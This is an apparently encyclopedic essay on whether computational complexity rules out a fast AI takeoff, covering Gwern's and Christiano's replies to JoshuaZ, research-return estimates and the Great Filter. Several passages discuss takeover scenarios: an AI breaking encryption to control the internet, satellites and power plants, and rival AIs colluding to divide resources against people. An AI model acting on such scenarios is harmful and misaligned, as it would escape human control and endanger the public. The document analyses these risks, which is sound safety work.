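In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern breaks the complexity argument into several premises. The argument assumes that most tasks that matter are in hard complexity classes, so even the best AI can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals. It also assumes that this advantage brings only slightly larger rewards, and that those rewards have only small long-term effects. Gwern considers every premise doubtful, and the argument fails if any one is false.

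Apart from the gap between worst cases and ordinary ones, the critic's best objection is that a small advantage can bring large gains. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, against 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The rating formula predicts that Komodo would score about 94% against him in single games, which becomes 99.8% over a five-game match. JoshuaZ had already answered a similar chess example by saying that it partly reflects how the rating system works, but he accepted that a small edge can bring large gains in financial markets and social manipulation.

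Gwern also discusses Naam's claim that each step of self-design gets harder. Suppose that designing an AI of intelligence N takes N² units of work. An AI with intelligence 2 that does 2 units of work can then design an AI with intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is about 70% of its own. This result depends on the amount of work being fixed. Gwern replies that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself, and could get further by using more computing power on the design.

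A LessWrong user later objected that Gwern had missed the main point. Gwern had shown that an AI could outperform people, but the argument was about whether it could improve itself rapidly and repeatedly. If designing a better AI gets harder faster than the AI's ability grows, each step takes longer than the one before. One reply was that being smarter can make the design work easier, since a slightly more capable programmer may think of a method that a less capable one would never find. Another was that an AI might need only one large improvement, because if a much better design exists and a roughly human-level AI finds it, its ability could jump suddenly.

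Economists can make the disagreement precise with a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, so doubling software efficiency also doubles the speed of research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. Progress slows down if r is below 1, as the LessWrong user expected, and accelerates if r is above 1. The table gives the time for ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, if the first takes a month.

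| r | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | about 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | about 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | about 2.5 months |

Even with r at 3.6, the thousandfold gain takes longer than a fast takeoff would allow. The AI could achieve it within weeks only if the first doubling took much less than a month.

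### Faster research, small gains

Two results from late 2026 test JoshuaZ's prediction that machines might research algorithms for a long time and gain little speed. The first is about matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that accounts for most of the computation in neural networks and has the same exponent as computing determinants. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered that exponent only from about 2.376 to 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. A second AI-generated proof in November established that no method can do better, as Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

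JoshuaZ was right that there was little room left below 2.4. There was even less than many experts thought, because they expected the exponent to be 2. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 cuts the number of operations to about a third, ignoring constant factors. Those factors matter a great deal because, as JoshuaZ had noted, they made the best theoretical method of the time slower on any grid of practical size, so programmers didn't use it. But AI lowered the exponent far more in one step than people had in over thirty years, so the research can go very fast even when the resulting speed-up is small.

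The second result is about the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the first deterministic method known to run in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of possible links. According to Aaronson, they credited AI with the main ideas. The result solved a decades-old problem but offers almost no practical gain. A method that makes random choices had achieved the same speed on average in the 1990s, and the best deterministic method with a known running time was slower only by a factor that stays below five for any realistic network. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had published a deterministic method that they proved was optimal, up to a constant factor, without knowing how long it took. The new result implies that their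 method already ran in linear time.

Both cases fit JoshuaZ's claim about basic procedures, but AI software as a whole has improved much faster. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. As with factoring, most of the gains came from using the basic procedures better. Developers improved designs and training methods but still relied on ordinary matrix multiplication.

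### Returns to AI research and the need for computing power

Estimates of r for AI research are very uncertain. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. The table shows how much the outcome depends on where r falls in this range. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that automated AI research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Either rate of progress would be extremely fast by historical standards, but much slower than a fast takeoff.

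Returns also don't seem to depend much on whether a problem is NP-hard. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish but well above 1 for programs that solve SAT, which is NP-complete. The estimates are rough, but they are evidence against using a problem's worst-case difficulty to predict how quickly practical programs for it will improve.

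Computing power may be a more serious limit. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and an AI that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for its experiments to run. This is Amdahl's law applied to research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the effect of this limit, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Extra research labour could easily make up for a shortage of computing power in one version of their model, but hardly at all in a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, and they couldn't tell from the data which version was right.

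*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives another reason to think hardware matters. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small-scale tests and a review of other studies, Gundlach's team could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from improvements that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An AI that could rewrite its software but not get more chips might therefore miss much of the benefit of its own discoveries. This supports JoshuaZ's view that a takeoff through software alone would be difficult, but because of limited hardware rather than P≠NP.

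## How likely he thought a fast takeoff was, and what he drew from the Great Filter

In the comments under rwallace's *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, JoshuaZ put the chance that P≠NP at 97%, the chance that P=NP is provable at about 1%, and the chance that the question is undecidable at about 2%. Undecidable here means that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that P=NP. Most of that 2% was for the case where P≠NP is true but unprovable, so he thought P=NP had little more than a 1% chance of being true.

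JoshuaZ gave no figure for a fast takeoff, but he placed "most of the probability mass" for one on the chance that P=NP and that someone could solve NP-complete problems quickly in practice. He put P=NP itself at about 1%, and the practical case can't be more likely than that. If that case made up more than half of his probability for a fast takeoff, the total had to be less than about 2%. Using Aaronson's current 96% confidence in P≠NP instead, the same reasoning would allow up to 8%.

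JoshuaZ then weakened this upper limit by adding a note about cousin_it's objection that real-world instances may be easy. If they are, a fast takeoff could also happen in the far more likely case that P≠NP. Even a 5% chance of a fast takeoff in that case would add nearly five percentage points to his estimate, most of which would no longer depend on P=NP. He left the original sentence unchanged and gave no new number, so 2% is best read as his view before he took the objection into account.

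### The exchange with Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, replied that if a fast takeoff was only about as likely as P=NP, JoshuaZ "should be breathing pretty easily". Christiano said he would bet his life against a dollar that P≠NP, but he didn't think this made a fast takeoff difficult. He was sure the computers of the time could run a program capable of a fast takeoff, but unsure how likely people were to stumble on such a program.

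Christiano also thought a fast SAT algorithm would be dangerous even without AI. If it ran in quadratic time, he thought, a smart person could probably use it to "go FOOM within a few weeks". JoshuaZ answered "Absolutely not", arguing that humans rarely had to solve NP-hard problems as they evolved and can't consciously redesign their own minds. Christiano explained that he meant a person gaining a dominant influence over society, not altering their own brain. The person could use the algorithm to search for a short program that behaved in some desired way, then use that program to get more out of the algorithm.

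To run such a search, the person might write a formula whose variables stand for the bits of an unknown program and for each step of its run on some test cases. The formula has a solution only if a program of that length passes every test within a set number of steps. The person can then find the program by fixing the variables one at a time and checking after each whether a solution still exists.

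JoshuaZ objected that general questions about what programs do are undecidable. This is true of programs that may run forever, but limiting the number of steps avoids the problem. He also objected, more practically, that many of the algorithm's best uses would last only as long as its owner kept it secret. Christiano has the stronger case, although writing tests that capture what the person really wants could be hard.

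JoshuaZ asked whether Christiano really put the probability of P=NP below one in a million, and whether he would bet on it. Christiano said his estimate was roughly one in a million and proposed a bet. If a proof of P≠NP became generally accepted, JoshuaZ would pay $10,000 with a probability of one in a million, an average of one cent. If an algorithm provably solved 3-SAT in time proportional to n⁴ or less, Christiano would pay $1 million. By his own estimate, Christiano's expected loss could have been as much as a dollar, against an expected gain of about a cent. He liked the bet anyway, because he expected to stop caring about the money if such an algorithm appeared.

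JoshuaZ wanted to pay $1,000 with a probability of one in 100,000, which is also one cent on average. He also wanted to raise the exponent from 4 to 7, since some problems in P have no known algorithm as fast as n⁴. He later reminded Christiano that he would accept the bet with these changes. Christiano doesn't appear to have answered, so they probably never agreed. Neither would have won yet, because P versus NP is still open and the 3-SAT algorithm from October 2026 is nowhere near polynomial.

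In a separate reply, Christiano admitted that he had been overconfident. He had considered only the ways he could be wrong if his general understanding of mathematics and computer science was right. Most of the risk of error came from the possibility that he and most computer scientists were "completely off base", which he thought was unlikely but "probably not 1 in a million". Many experts had believed the exponential time hypothesis before it was refuted, which supports his decision to lower his confidence.

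### A test for people who call a fast takeoff implausible

JoshuaZ also challenged people who dismissed a fast takeoff. One of them was a commenter under snarles's LessWrong post *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention*. (The attribution of these replies to JoshuaZ rests on their content.) He asked the commenter six questions:

1. How fast is a "fast" takeoff?
2. How unlikely must something be to count as implausible?
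3. How likely is it that P=NP?
4. How likely is it that BQP contains NP, so that quantum computers could solve NP-complete problems efficiently?
5. How plausible is it that a strong AI could build practical quantum computers before taking off?
6. How likely is a fast takeoff if P=NP or BQP contains NP?

The answers have to fit together, because a fast takeoff in a world where P=NP is only one way for a fast takeoff to happen:

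P(fast takeoff) ≥ P(fast takeoff given P=NP) × P(P=NP)

JoshuaZ at first did not multiply the probability of P=NP by the chance of a fast takeoff in that case, and corrected this when another commenter noticed. He put the probability of P=NP at 1%, so if a fast takeoff would then have an even chance, its overall probability is at least 0.5%. The possibility that quantum computers could solve NP problems efficiently can raise this minimum. To avoid double counting, it should cover only the case where P≠NP but BQP contains NP.

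The commenter replied, "Fast FOOM is as plausible as P=NP, agreed." This answer passes the test and is close to JoshuaZ's position before his note on cousin_it. Only people who consider a fast takeoff much less likely than P=NP, while accepting that P=NP would probably cause one, fail the test. The test doesn't estimate how likely a fast takeoff is if P≠NP, which is where JoshuaZ and Christiano disagreed most.

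### Breaking encryption

In his most concrete scenario, JoshuaZ suggested that an AI with internet access might find a practical polynomial-time method for factoring and then control much of the internet "quite quickly". Such a method would break RSA encryption, and finding one doesn't require P=NP.

If P=NP in a practical sense, an AI could do much more. JoshuaZ expected it to break many other encryption systems, design new circuits for itself and take over poorly protected satellites and power plants. When another commenter said that all encryption would fail, JoshuaZ pointed out that one-time pads would survive. A one-time pad combines a message with a random key that is at least as long as the message and is never reused, so no amount of computing power can recover the message without the key.

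Christiano thought breaking RSA was "about the least threatening thing" a reasonably intelligent agent could do. A commenter under snarles's post expected a machine intelligence to steal keys from the computers at either end of a conversation. These objections make the factoring scenario less important without making AI any safer. JoshuaZ noted that someone who found an efficient factoring method could do a lot more damage by keeping it secret.

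AI systems did find weaknesses in encryption in late 2026. In November, Digg reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in the older 1024-bit form of RSA, one of which concerns factoring such keys in bulk. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

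These findings support JoshuaZ's idea that an AI could discover new attacks on encryption even if P≠NP, but they are still a long way from his scenario of an AI seizing the internet. That AI would need an attack that works on widely used systems, and would have to use it before people replaced those systems. The two companies told the US government before their announcement, and they are moving their own systems to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect.

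### Dangers that don't need a fast takeoff

Snarles worried about a singleton, a single power that rules most of humanity, and drew on Hanson's point that one is less likely if many groups compete to build AI and none gets far ahead. JoshuaZ replied that if a fast takeoff is a serious risk, a close race makes things "much worse", because it greatly increases the chance that some group will switch on its AI with inadequate safety precautions or none.

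The commenter who dismissed a fast takeoff also expected competing powers with AI to deter a slow one. JoshuaZ asked what would stop the AIs from working together. He imagined one AI whose only goal was to make paperclips and another whose only goal was to make stamps. The two products use mostly different elements, so the AIs could agree to share resources, and people would be as badly off as with only one of them. He thought more AIs without human values might even reduce humanity's chances, since each would be another competitor for resources. His example shows that competition doesn't guarantee safety, but it assumes the AIs would find it easier to bargain with each other than with people.

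He wrote that a future without a singleton would be pretty good if AI couldn't take off and people achieved "clinical immortality". But a singleton AI whose values were almost right could create a very bad world for people.

JoshuaZ does not appear to have given an overall probability of an AI catastrophe. His April 2015 LessWrong post, *Astronomy, space exploration and the Great Filter*, discusses AI alongside other threats to humanity but gives no percentage for it. He does not seem to have revised his earlier figures in any later statement under that handle.

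### Why AI is unlikely to be the Great Filter

The Great Filter, a term Hanson coined, is whatever makes it rare for lifeless matter to produce a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. The Filter could be in our past, if some early step such as the origin of life is extremely unlikely, or in our future, if civilisations like ours usually fail before they spread. Unfriendly AI might seem an obvious reason for such failures.

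Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, explained in a 2010 blog post why unfriendly AI is a poor candidate for the Great Filter. An AI that destroyed its makers and took over the resources around it would replace one expanding civilisation with another, and astronomers would still see the expansion. Gregory Lewis made the same argument in 2012 in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, posted on LessWrong and also on his own site as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. He added that the more confident someone is that the Filter is ahead of us, the less they should worry about unfriendly AI compared with other dangers.

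JoshuaZ accepted this argument. His 2015 post cites a search of 100,000 galaxies that found no major sign of advanced technology. In an earlier discussion, he contrasted AI with nanotechnology, which could wipe out a civilisation without leaving anything visible from far away. He also imagined a physics experiment that sets off a destructive bubble growing at one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. If civilisations often destroyed themselves this way, astronomers would notice the effect on nearby stars. (The attribution of his comments in this discussion also rests on their content.)

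XiXiDu went further in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, suggesting that the empty sky might show that unfriendly AI isn't the most dangerous risk to humanity. But this doesn't follow if the Filter is in the past. A commenter in the earlier discussion illustrated the problem with made-up probabilities:

| Possibility | Before looking at the sky | After seeing no aliens |
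|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life is common and visible | 20% | 0% |
| It is common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% |
| It arises often but destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% |
| It is rare | 70% | 87.5% |

The empty sky rules out the first possibility, so the other three become proportionally more likely. It also rules out AIs that often arise and spread visibly, since they belong in the first row. But the most likely remaining possibility is that intelligent life is rare. In that case there may have been no other civilisations nearby to build an AI, and the empty sky is almost no evidence about how dangerous it would be to build one here.

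The commenter added that the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers like oneself, nearly eliminates the last row and leaves the two middle rows at about 50% each. JoshuaZ agreed with most of this. He was arguing only that if much of the Filter lies ahead, AI probably isn't a major part of it.

He made the same qualification in 2015, writing that any discovery that moves more of the Filter into the past makes AI a larger share of the total risk to humanity. He thought that finding life on Mars, Europa or Titan would be a strong sign that the origin of life is not the Filter. By his reasoning, such a discovery should make the future look more dangerous overall but reduce AI's share of the danger.

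This reasoning does not depend on how quickly an AI takes off. An AI that needed fifty years to overpower its makers could still spread for millions of years afterwards, so the absence of visible alien AIs is no evidence for or against JoshuaZ's complexity argument.

### AIs that spread at nearly the speed of light

A commenter under Lewis's post suggested that AIs might spread so fast that nobody sees them coming, because light from the start of their expansion would reach a distant planet only shortly before they did. Someone whose reply matches JoshuaZ's later post called this "sort of valid" but extremely unlikely, because the AIs would have to travel implausibly close to the speed of light.

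The warning time is the AI's travel time minus the light's travel time. The table gives it for a distance of 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy. The last column gives the share of AIs that would still be on their way to Earth, out of those whose light has had time to reach us since they started spreading. The calculation treats their starting places and times as random and ignores the expansion of the universe.

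| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning time | Share visible but not yet here |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100,000 years | 87.5% |
| 90% | about 11,000 years | 27% |
| 99% | about 1,000 years | 3% |
| 99.9% | about 100 years | 0.3% |

In 2015 JoshuaZ wrote that an AI would need to travel at 99% of the speed of light or faster to avoid being noticed. He doubted this was practical, because the AI would collide with the thin gas and dust between stars and would have to slow down to use the resources it reached. The commenter who had proposed the idea replied that particle accelerators already push particles much closer to light speed, and that the only implausible part was stopping safely. Stopping is a serious difficulty because, at 99.9% of the speed of light, each kilogram of a probe carries about as much energy as 460 megatons of TNT.

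A later commenter recalled *Eternity in Six Hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, as showing that it isn't very hard to send self-copying probes to other galaxies at close to light speed. The paper considers speeds of up to 99% of light speed, which just reaches JoshuaZ's threshold.

Even at that speed, invisibility doesn't fully explain the empty sky. If such AIs were common enough for us to expect to see one on its way, we should expect more than thirty others to have arrived already. The commenter who proposed the idea answered that people can only exist in places no AI has reached, so we shouldn't be surprised that none has come. Another replied that if AIs were common and spread this fast, they would have taken most habitable planets long ago, and nearly all civilisations with empty skies would have arisen much earlier than ours. This is a better objection than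 JoshuaZ's because it doesn't depend on how fast a probe can go.

JoshuaZ also considered AIs that spread in secret. He thought it unlikely that every AI would choose stealth over speed. He also expected that slow, hidden AIs would eventually run into each other and fight on a scale visible to even simple telescopes. A commenter on his post suggested that superintelligent AIs might prove to each other how they make decisions and divide up territory peacefully.

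Hanson's view has moved towards fast expansion. In 2010 he wrote that the disaster that explains the empty sky couldn't be an unfriendly AI "because that should be visible". In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson describes Hanson's later view that any civilisation serious about spreading would approach the limits set by physics, so from outside it would look like a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light. People on Earth could see it only when its edge had almost arrived. If so, Hanson's original reason for ruling out AI no longer holds, but the objection about our late place in history still applies.

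The idea that AI is the Filter has also come back. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses a paper by the astronomer Michael Garrett, who proposes that advanced AI limits how long technological civilisations last. Grace's objection doesn't apply if the AI is destroyed along with its makers, for example in a war fought with AI weapons, or if it never leaves its solar system. But if civilisations are common, nearly all would have to end in one of these ways, because even a few expanding AIs could be visible across a huge region of space.
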